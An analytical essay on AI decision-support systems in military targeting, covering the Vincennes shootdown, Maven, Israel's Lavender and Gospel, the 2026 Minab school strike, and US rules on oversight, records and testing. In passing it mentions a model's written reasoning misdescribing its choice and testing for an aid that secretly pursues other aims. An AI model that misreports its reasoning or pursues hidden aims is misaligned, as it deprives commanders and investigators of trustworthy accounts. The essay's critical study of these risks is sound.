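Nobody has run such an experiment inside a headquarters at war. The public evidence on AI-DSS in real operations comes from journalism, official statements, interviews and a few investigations, and many interviewees spoke anonymously. This evidence has no control group, so it can't show what the same staff would have done without the software. Governments also keep the most useful records secret, such as those of how often a system's recommendations were wrong and how often officers rejected them. But the available evidence does cover officers in large organisations, under real pressure, whose decisions killed people.

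None of the systems in these cases appears to be a full ethical decision aid. The closest is the US military's Maven Smart System. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and to draft a legal justification for each strike. A New York Times report, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, describes a smaller role, in which Claude helps intelligence officers find points of interest but does not directly create targets. Even if Claude does draft justifications, that falls short of ethical advice, because it means finding reasons for a strike, and an ethical decision aid would also have to look for reasons against it.

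### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and displayed the results to the crew. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of the plane as a civilian airliner.

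In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), however, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, points out that Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type. The crew therefore had no correct identification to reject. Aegis's data did accurately show the plane climbing steadily to 13,500 feet. The only transponder code it received from the plane was a type that civilian aircraft use, though military aircraft can use it too. Yet the crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them.

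The belief began with a reading on a separate device. An operator selected the airliner as it took off from Bandar Abbas, which civilian and military aircraft shared. The device's range setting did not follow the plane automatically, and the operator left it on the airport for almost 90 seconds. When a military code appeared, probably from an aircraft on the ground, the operator thought it came from the airliner. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that an officer had a sailor check the flight timetable. The sailor did not find the airliner's flight, partly because the control room was dark, the time zones differed and the plane had left late.

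Shortly before the captain fired, another operator repeatedly announced that the plane was descending, although the operator's own screen showed it climbing. The officer who advised the captain passed this on without checking the screen in front of him. He later testified that the data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone who is already sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit.

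The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend, and the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the plane and deciding to fire.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crowe thought it probably hadn't settled the decision, while General George Crist, who headed US Central Command (Centcom), thought it might have been pivotal. The investigating admiral concluded that the captain might not have fired had he relied only on the system's data. The military was judging its own people, so its conclusion that they weren't negligent deserves some caution. Its finding about altitude is much stronger because it comes from the ship's recordings and contradicts the crew's testimony.

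The crew trusted each other's spoken reports, and the large screens that the captain used could not show altitude in real time. Automation bias does not describe this very well, and neither does algorithm aversion, because the crew did not weigh the machine's advice and refuse it. Crowe recommended displaying whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A planning aid could fail in the same way if its forecast contradicts the staff's briefing but appears only on a screen that the commander never opens.

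### Maven and the size of a targeting staff

Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff find targets, choose weapons and coordinate strikes. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. The corps also cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100.

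The comparison shows that the work now takes far fewer people, but not that 20 people catch as many mistakes as 2,000. Much of the old work was probably copying and sorting, which software does well. But a large staff may also include someone who remembers, for example, that a barracks closed three years ago. Based on Defense Department data, Military Times puts Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 per cent, so it matters how carefully people check the results.

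The time available to check each target depends on how many targets the commander wants. Twenty people working 12 hours a day have 240 hours between them, which allows six hours for each of 40 targets but only about 14 minutes for each of 1,000. The software makes the longer list possible, and the commander decides whether to use that list.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Two AI-DSS that Israel has used in Gaza are central to the public debate. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender helps to identify people as suspected militants. The most detailed allegations about Lavender come from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the magazine +972 in April 2024. They said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians early in the war, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the person was male. They put its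 error rate at about 10 per cent. They also said that the army allowed a strike on a junior militant even when it expected the strike to kill 15 or 20 civilians.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to assess each target individually, including the expected harm to civilians. Kahn and colleagues, citing 2024 reporting by Dwoskin, also think the claim that decisions took seconds was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders were willing to accept.

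Even if +972's figures are right, some of them reflect human choices rather than the software's output. A system can score how closely a person resembles known militants, but someone must choose the score that puts a person on the list. If 10 per cent of the 37,000 names were errors, 3,700 people were listed by mistake, and a stricter cut-off would presumably have produced a shorter list with fewer errors. People also choose how long to spend reviewing each name. A team with 240 working hours a day could review 37,000 names in less than a day at 20 seconds each, but would need 51 days at 20 minutes each.

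Commanders set the limit on civilian deaths independently of Lavender's calculations. In December 2024, the New York Times separately reported that an order issued on the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces followed the law. An army could apply the same limit to a list that analysts wrote by hand. Public sources therefore cannot show how many of the deaths in Gaza resulted from the software and how many from the limits that commanders set.

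### The school in Minab

The clearest case of civilian deaths linked to outdated intelligence in the 2026 war with Iran happened on its first day, 28 February. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, including a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The fullest public account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), includes Bloomberg's interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. It reports that two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives two other counts, at least 168 children and 14 teachers from Iranian state media and a total of 156 people from Amnesty International.

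The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images suggest that its separation from the base was complete by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Guard facility. Personnel entered this outdated record into Maven along with other potential targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day.

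Some software apparently did warn about old data. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform flagged records that needed rechecking, and that commanders ignored these alerts to save time. A Romanian summary of the same report, Antena 3's *CNN*, adds that a senior officer had to approve adding flagged sites to the target list. If CNN's sources are right, someone with authority knowingly accepted the risk of relying on old data.

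Yet according to the Los Angeles Times, some Centcom personnel expected Maven itself to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. They may have taken the lack of a warning to mean that the record was sound. That would be an error of omission, the kind that the West Point experiment could not measure. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared where officers built the target list and people who later used Maven never saw them, but no official has confirmed this.

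NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a New York Times report that targeting staff worked from seven-year-old satellite images in which no school was visible. This is hard to explain, because imagery of that age would date from about 2019, when the pitch and the painted walls were already there. Perhaps the image was older than reported or too coarse, or perhaps nobody recognised what it showed. A better database would have prevented only some of these mistakes.

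The specialists most likely to ask about a school did not review the site. They worked on the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams, which map where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's had shrunk from ten people to one. Their reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and officials do not know whether a review would have caught the error.

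### How far AI was responsible

Official accounts of the cause have changed. In March, officials conducting the inquiry told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view from former military officials, who pointed to old data that people had entered and maintained. By September, officials involved in the inquiry were listing overreliance on AI among the causes. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, says that humans keep the final authority over what to attack, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

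These statements conflict less than they seem to, because people created the false record, failed to correct it and approved the strike, and Maven also recommended the site. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials have openly said Maven helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons in the campaign. But nobody has shown that the school would have survived without Maven. On 23 October, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry and that AI's role was unresolved.

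The strike might have happened anyway. The Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list, so human planners could easily have chosen the site. The database problems are also much older than Maven. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the main target database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and in the mid-2010s some American target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

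However, according to the Los Angeles Times account, staff used Maven to cut hours of work on target lists to several minutes. Those hours may have given people a chance to notice something odd. Faster work also lets a force strike more targets in a day. If one record in 200 is badly wrong, 1,000 strikes will include about five such errors. At a slower pace, a first disaster might prompt a check of the remaining records before the other errors lead to strikes. Most plausibly, AI made an existing weakness more dangerous, though the evidence comes mainly from anonymous officials, some of whom may have wanted to shift blame from their own units.

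An ethical decision aid using the same record would have approved the strike. It would have forecast almost no civilian deaths at a naval facility with no known civilians, so raising the commander's weight on civilian lives from 1 to 100 would have made little difference. Checking the record's age would have been far more useful. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies.

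### When capacity no longer limits destruction

The Minab strike resulted from a mistake about what the target was, but Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany are concerned with what could happen even if every target were correctly identified. Shereshevsky sets out the theoretical argument in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. International humanitarian law never requires armies to attack every lawful target, and they have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and strike them all. AI-DSS weaken this last limit by producing targets much faster, so armies may come closer to attacking everything the law allows.

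Proportionality does little to prevent this, because it applies to each attack separately. Suppose planners expect every strike to kill two civilians, and lawyers correctly approve each one. An army that finds 100 targets a year will kill about 200 civilians, and will presumably choose the targets that matter most. If it finds 5,000, it may kill 10,000 civilians without anyone having to decide that the larger total is acceptable, and many of them will die in strikes on targets it would once have ignored.

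Evidence from Israel offers some support for the premise. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of Israel's military, said in 2023 that a system used in the May 2021 war had produced 100 targets a day in Gaza, where analysts had previously found about 50 a year. He said the military attacked about half of the new targets. If so, human selection still limited the number of strikes, but the limit was far higher than before. Kochavi was promoting his army's technology, and intelligence work speeds up in wartime with or without AI, so the comparison probably overstates the software's effect.

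Shereshevsky acknowledges that it is not known whether destruction would have been lower without AI. A government determined to strike widely might do so with whatever staff it has. In March 1945, American bombers killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night without a list of individual targets. That was area bombing, though, and Shereshevsky and Shany are concerned with attacks that would each pass legal review. The number of strikes may also be limited by something other than the supply of targets. If an air force can drop only 200 bombs a day and already has 300 good targets, finding another 1,000 will not increase the number of strikes, but it might help the air force choose better targets.

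Researchers with access to military records could test the argument by comparing strikes before and after a unit adopts an AI-DSS, while accounting for the supply of aircraft and munitions. If the argument is right, units short of targets should increase their strikes sharply, while units short of munitions should change theirs little. The additional strikes should also hit less valuable targets.

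This argument is a reason for planning aids to assess strikes together as well as one by one. Total harm depends on a commander's early choices, such as how many targets to pursue and when to stop. An aid could forecast civilian deaths for the whole operation and prompt the commander to accept or reject that figure before adding targets. Shereshevsky and Shany would go further and tighten the law on proportionality for strikes that use these systems.

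### What thresholds reveal

A limit on expected civilian deaths quantifies how much a force values civilian lives relative to a target, which official statements leave vague. If a force will accept up to *T* civilian deaths to hit a target worth *V*, it values each civilian life at no more than *V*/*T*. Raising the limit from 5 to 20 for the same kind of target cuts this figure to a quarter, unless the force also comes to think the target is worth four times as much. Israeli officers might sincerely have thought so after the attack of 7 October 2023. The new limit would show that the relative value had changed, but not whether the officers valued civilians less or the deaths of militants more.

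Rules can show priorities even when they contain no numbers. After an Iraqi missile hit the USS Stark in 1987, killing 37 sailors, the US Navy told its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first. It put much less effort into helping them recognise airliners. The Department of Defense investigators found that ships in the Gulf lacked current information on civilian schedules, routes and transponder codes, although more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the area each week. The Navy's preparations gave more weight to preventing another attack like the one on the Stark than to protecting airline passengers, although it would certainly have said that it valued their lives.

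American statements about the 2026 war are harder to interpret. Hegseth promised "No stupid rules of engagement" (The Intercept, 2026) and later said in an interview that "we never target civilians" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). These statements can both be true, because a force can avoid deliberately targeting civilians while doing little to find out where they are. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime, and said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council's work, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

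The decisions to cut civilian harm teams, leave them out of planning and set aside alerts suggest that senior officials gave speed more weight than verification. This is fairly good evidence of their values, because they had alternatives. At an hour per record, 80 analysts working 12-hour days could have rechecked 1,000 targets in little more than a day, if they had access to recent imagery.

Other choices are weaker evidence. According to CNN's sources, analysts first updated records of mobile targets and of those most dangerous to American forces. They may have put their own troops ahead of Iranian civilians, but anyone trying to keep a target list accurate would also start with missile launchers, which, unlike buildings, can move overnight. Commanders may also have believed that a fast opening attack would shorten the war and save lives on both sides.

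An institution's choices may not express one set of values. The analyst who recorded the changes at Minab, the commanders who wanted a list quickly and the defence secretary who cut the review teams all acted for the same military. If engineers trained an ethical decision aid on the resulting target list, it would learn the priorities of whoever prevailed, and would treat a shortage of reviewers as evidence of low concern for civilians. Training it on official statements would teach it that the military never targets civilians, but not how long to spend checking a building. An aid could instead require the commander to enter the minutes available for each check and the maximum age of the records they would accept before approving a list of 1,000 targets. A superior could then see both numbers before the strikes began.

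## Official guidance compared with the evidence

International law, internal orders and political promises together determine whether commanders have to record such numbers. The American rules deal mostly with how officers supervise a machine, and much less with the values and assumptions officers bring to it.

### What is in force

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires commanders and operators to use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023). Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive covers weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. An ethical decision aid would therefore fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*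 would narrow the gap by treating the whole AI-enabled "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would probably cover Maven, but perhaps not an aid that helped a commander choose between two plans a week before a strike.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to all AI across the military and intelligence agencies. President Trump signed it on 5 June to speed up adoption, replacing a Biden administration memorandum. The new memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has done so.

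The Pentagon has five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A 2021 memo turned them into six tenets on matters such as oversight and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of the subject for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, says the department has signalled that it should implement the tenets, but that they are not an instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

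Most international documents on military AI are political commitments. They include the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and the outcome documents of the REAIM summits, a series of conferences on military AI that began in The Hague the same year. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) criticises their language as abstract. The group wrote the briefing for informal UN exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, which could set an agenda but not bind any army.

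| Rule | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|
| International humanitarian law | Every party to an armed conflict |
| Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Pentagon personnel, for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| White House memorandum (2026) | US military and intelligence agencies, for all AI |
| Pentagon principles (2020) and tenets (2021) | Pentagon personnel, though the tenets are only a memo |
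| JSP 936, the UK's policy on dependable AI (2024) | UK Ministry of Defence personnel |
| NATO's principles of responsible use (2021) | Nobody in law; the allies agreed to them as policy |
| Political Declaration and REAIM documents | Nobody in law; governments endorsed them voluntarily |

Congress may add to this list. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill contains detailed rules on human supervision and records (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The House committee's version would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*), so it might apply to an ethical decision aid. Negotiators have been working on a final version combining the two (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair'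 Reform*).

Rules also need people to apply them. The Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way. Four said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate, and some were at an early stage.

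### Training and human judgement

The White House memorandum orders a curriculum on what AI systems can and cannot do. Such training could reduce both automation bias and algorithm aversion. The best evidence for this is that the West Point cadets were relatively resistant to wrong advice, although their training may explain only part of that resistance. A general warning did not help the Australian trainees benefit from correct labels, so a course that mainly teaches officers that AI makes mistakes could leave them no better at telling good advice from bad. Officers need to know which kinds of output fail and how often.

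This training also does not cover the officer's own errors. An officer can know an aid's forecasting record perfectly and still enter an *a* that does not reflect their values. Games that gave people feedback on their biases had effects that lasted for months, so a few hours on the subject may be worth adding to the curriculum.

Directive 3000.09 also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, to prevent machines from killing without a human decision. The Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has no clear definition. *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, adds that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision and co-wrote the West Point study, worries less about changes to the directive, but he told NOTUS that it would be useful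 for Congress to put the human role into law (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

The evidence suggests that requiring a human decision does little by itself. Humans approved the Minab strike, and humans made every choice in the experiment where half the cadets changed their minds about whose lives to spare. A rule would do more if it specified what the person must do. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want one named individual to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. They also want operators to review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle.

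The Pentagon may be giving AI a larger role in targeting. It revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text anticipates systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says that AI-enhanced decisions need unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply any. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

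### Records and testing

The Senate committee's draft would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the Pentagon to preserve the model's written reasoning. These records would help officers check claims before acting on them and help investigators reconstruct mistakes.

Records help investigators. Without the Vincennes's recordings, they might have accepted the crew's mistaken testimony about the airliner's altitude. Records help less at the moment of decision, particularly if they consist of a model's own explanation. Llama 2's explanation misdescribed an option even when the model chose the answer its designers wanted. Human Rights Watch also points out that a system can be opaque because nobody knows what data went into it, because the information is secret, or because staff lack the time and training to question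 it. Written reasoning solves none of these problems. The most useful record for a planning aid would probably list the date of each source, the weights in use, the model version, and every figure that someone changed by hand.

Testing should catch unreliable systems before they reach a headquarters. The White House memorandum ordered standard testing methods within 120 days, and ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* describes an earlier legal provision that sets up a Pentagon team to assess models. The Senate draft would give the Pentagon's operational testing office a large role, but the Arms Control Association reports that the department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

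Tests can establish a good deal about forecasts, but ruling out rare errors takes many cases. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one recommendation in 200 is badly wrong, testers need about 600 independent cases with no such error. Conditions also change, and Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

An ethical decision aid poses a further difficulty for testers because nobody can mark its moral advice right or wrong. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose measuring how faithfully a system follows its operators' intent, which would detect an aid that secretly pursued something else. But an aid that faithfully applied an inaccurate description of a commander's values would still pass. Testers could also check whether an aid excludes unlawful plans, keeps its estimates steady when the user hints at a preference,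 and gives the same ranking when someone rewords the question.

Sources also disagree about where to test. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend deploying their proposed tools in command centres during real operations, so that users can develop good practice and engineers can learn from them. Human Rights Watch objects to using the battlefield as a substitute for testing beforehand. Each position is reasonable for some tools. A quartermaster can correct a poor ammunition schedule, but acting on a bad target list may kill people before anyone notices the mistake. A headquarters could run an ethical decision aid alongside a real operation without showing its advice to the commander, then compare the aid's forecasts with what happened.

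### Time to check and the power to refuse

Human Rights Watch wants states to keep AI-assisted operations to a speed and scale that human users can handle. It argues that an army cannot choose a faster method and then use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. But armies value the speed, and the group's briefing cites ASGARD, a British targeting system that the army tried in Estonia in 2025 and presented as cutting a process of hours or days to minutes.

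More time helps most when there is a fact to look up. An hour with recent imagery might have saved the school in Minab. But in the trolley experiment, a forced pause did not make philosophers' judgements depend less on the order of the cases. A rule that gave a commander an extra hour to choose between plans A and B would help little unless it also gave the commander something useful to do in that hour, such as reconsidering the choice with the outcomes stated as survivors instead of casualties.

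Reviewing targets can take a long time. If a staff reviewed 1,000 targets at four stages, spending ten minutes on each target at each stage, it would need 667 hours of work, or nearly three days for a team of 20 working 12 hours a day. A commander who wanted to strike all 1,000 on the first day would have to start the review earlier, find more reviewers or shorten the list. It seems reasonable to expect a commander to do any of these.

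The power to override is the simplest safeguard for a weapon that might act on its own, and the Senate draft would require methods for stopping a system and taking manual control. A decision aid only advises, so its user can already refuse. Refusing at the right times is harder, and the evidence suggests that people err both by accepting bad advice and by dismissing valid warnings. Cadets accepted advice to sacrifice civilians, while commanders reportedly ignored alerts about old data before the Minab strike.

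False alarms could make the second problem worse. Suppose five records in a list of 1,000 are badly wrong, and an aid flags four of them along with 10 per cent of the sound ones. It would issue about 104 warnings, of which 100 would be mistaken, and officers would soon learn to dismiss the warnings. Yet a team of 20 could check all 104 in one morning, at half an hour each. It would therefore make sense to let officers reject a recommendation to strike at any time, but dismiss a warning about civilians only after someone had checked it.

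### Legal judgement and the cost of not using AI

International law leaves proportionality judgments to commanders, but does not let them apply whatever values they like. Dorsey (2025) explains in *Proportionality under Pressure* that, under the reasonable commander standard, a decision is judged against what a trained and competent commander would decide in similar conditions, acting in good faith on the information known at the time.

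The reasonable commander standard limits how closely an aid may follow its user. If a commander sincerely places little value on civilian lives and an aid reproduces that view exactly, with an *a* of 0.1, the aid's accuracy would not excuse an attack that a reasonable commander would have judged excessive. The standard does not supply a correct *a*. It rules out extreme judgements but leaves many others open, because reasonable commanders can disagree about plans A and B.

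Dorsey mainly fears that calculation will replace this judgement. Several Western forces have used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", a number of expected civilian deaths below which officers may approve a strike without going to a higher authority. Officers may start to treat this approval threshold as a measure of what is lawful. Dorsey expects AI-DSS to strengthen that tendency, because they produce such figures quickly and present them as optimal. Dorsey quotes a 2024 warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that algorithms trained on permissive targeting rules would cause civilian deaths "at greater speed and on a larger scale".

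Dorsey also worries about anchoring, in which the first figure people see pulls their own estimate towards it. Suppose the commander expects plan B to kill 14 civilians. With an *a* of 1.1 and a *b* of 1, plan B scores 39.6 and loses to plan A's 41. The aid then shows an estimate of 10, the commander revises theirs to 12, and plan B wins with 41.8. The change is a mistake if the commander had information the aid lacked, but an improvement if the aid's casualty estimates have usually been more accurate than the commander's.

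Human Rights Watch goes further and calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states adopt adequate safeguards. It argues partly that automation bias leads users to defer to machines. The experiments with military personnel give this only mixed support, since Israeli personnel trusted AI intelligence less than human intelligence and West Point cadets seldom switched answers. Its argument about unreliable information is stronger because it does not depend on deference. An officer who thinks hard about a target and applies the law carefully can still reach the wrong decision if they do not know that the target is a school.

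Supporters of AI reply that human staffs have made terrible mistakes without it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. According to the official American account, the embassy had moved and the targeting databases still had its old address, so software using those databases would have failed too. But in Kunduz, the aircraft's crew sent the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters that had them on its no-strike list, and nobody there noticed the match in time. A simple automatic check might well have saved the 42 people who died.

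The White House memorandum asserts that AI can make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians. There is good public evidence that AI increases speed, but little that it reduces civilian deaths. The Kunduz case suggests looking for that evidence in software that only compares proposed targets with a list of protected sites. Such software can prevent attacks without proposing any, and a moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions need not forbid it. An ethical decision aid could start by making the same comparison.

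### Do the rules cover commanders' own values?

The White House memorandum does not require commanders or institutions to examine their values, record them before planning, or test their assumptions about adversaries and partners. It refers to "American values" without ranking them and describes the US military as the most effective and moral in history, but it includes no procedure for checking this statement of values. The Pentagon's 2020 principles include reducing unintended bias in AI, which is different from bias in the people using it. Its 2021 tenets encourage work with allies on norms "grounded in shared values", which assumes that the allies share them.

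The proposed rules come slightly closer. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, would require detailed records of how commanders made decisions, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*. Anyone who later studied those records, or the ones in the Senate draft, could learn an institution's priorities. Human Rights Watch wants each state to set out in its doctrine how it will maintain its standard of civilian protection when it uses AI, which would at least give auditors a stated value to compare with later choices.

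Ordinary planning doctrine already does more than these AI rules. NATO planners must assess how other parties may respond, and the commander's intent partly records the commander's values before any advice is given. But the intent rarely states a trade-off as definite as *a*, and nobody has to compare it with the commander's earlier choices.

Assumptions about adversaries also influence the AI rules. The memorandum says competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight, and the unpublished targeting doctrine suggests adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. Both assumptions may be right, but if each side automates because it expects the other to, both expectations will come true. The memorandum orders intelligence agencies to study foreign AI technology, use and governance, and orders a strategy for sharing the findings with allies. Those agencies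 could record forecasts of what a rival will deploy by a certain date and check them later.

### Who sets a model's values

The company that trains a model and the government that buys it both influence an aid's values before a commander enters any. In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over who should set the limits on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic would not allow the military to use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

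The White House memorandum of June requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or materially change a system that the military depends on without the government's approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring stresses in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Control over updates helps planners, since a vendor's change could otherwise make the same aid recommend plan B one week and plan A the next.

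But the values a model applies depend on its training and on how engineers steer it, not just on who controls it. Anthropic's limits concerned what the military could use Claude for, and either side could have won that dispute without changing how Claude weighs soldiers against civilians at a river crossing. The memorandum requires models to be steerable, meaning that users can shape them to pursue a given set of objectives, and it forbids "ideological bias" without defining it. Officials might therefore disagree about whether a high weight on civilian lives is ideological or ordinary military ethics. Publishing the permitted range for *a* would at least let them argue about the same range.

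### Proposals that go further

Several additions to the official guidance would address commanders' self-knowledge and their view of other parties more directly. The existing evidence is only partly relevant to most of these additions.

| Proposal | Error it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Show competing values side by side | Following whichever advice came last | Indirect: cadets received opposing advice in sequence, not together |
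| Record a judgement before seeing advice | Anchoring on the aid's answer | Partial: West Point cadets answered first and seldom switched, but no group saw the advice first |
| Use an independent red team | Assumptions that the whole staff shares | Indirect: experts and models have played opponents, but those studies did not compare the resulting plans |
| Consult rival models | The habits of a single model | Partial: models disagree about the same crisis, but the studies did not measure whether this helps a staff |
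| Log stated and revealed values | Misdescribed or unstable values | Partial: profiles predicted how medics behaved, but the trials did not test whether seeing a profile helps |

The aid should show competing values side by side only after a lawyer has removed the unlawful plans. Otherwise it would present an attack on civilians as one reasonable option among several. The order of the arguments could also influence the commander, so the aid should vary which one comes first.

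Recording commanders' judgements before they see the aid's takes a few minutes and needs no new technology. It would make anchoring visible, though it would not prevent it. If a commander's casualty estimates moved towards the aid's in 40 successive exercises, the staff could check whether the commander's first estimates or the aid's had been closer to the results.

A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan and the assumptions behind it. It can find what the staff missed only if it starts from different material. A team that works from the aid's summary will miss whatever the summary left out, so it should have the original intelligence reports. It should also answer to someone other than the commander whose plan it criticises.

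The White House memorandum tells agencies to buy from several vendors, mainly to avoid dependence on one supplier. This has also made it easier for planners to use rival models. How much that helps planning depends on how far the models share their errors. If each of two models misses a false assumption 30 per cent of the time, both will miss it 9 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, and about 20 per cent of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Models trained on much the same public text may be closer to the second case, or worse.

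The log is the most direct response to poor self-knowledge, and perhaps the hardest to introduce. Investigators could use it as evidence against a commander, so commanders would have a reason to enter safe phrases and conventional weights. Armies could reduce that problem by keeping two records. Auditors could read an official record of the weights, forecasts and changes behind each real plan, while only the officer and an instructor would see a private record of the officer's answers to training exercises.
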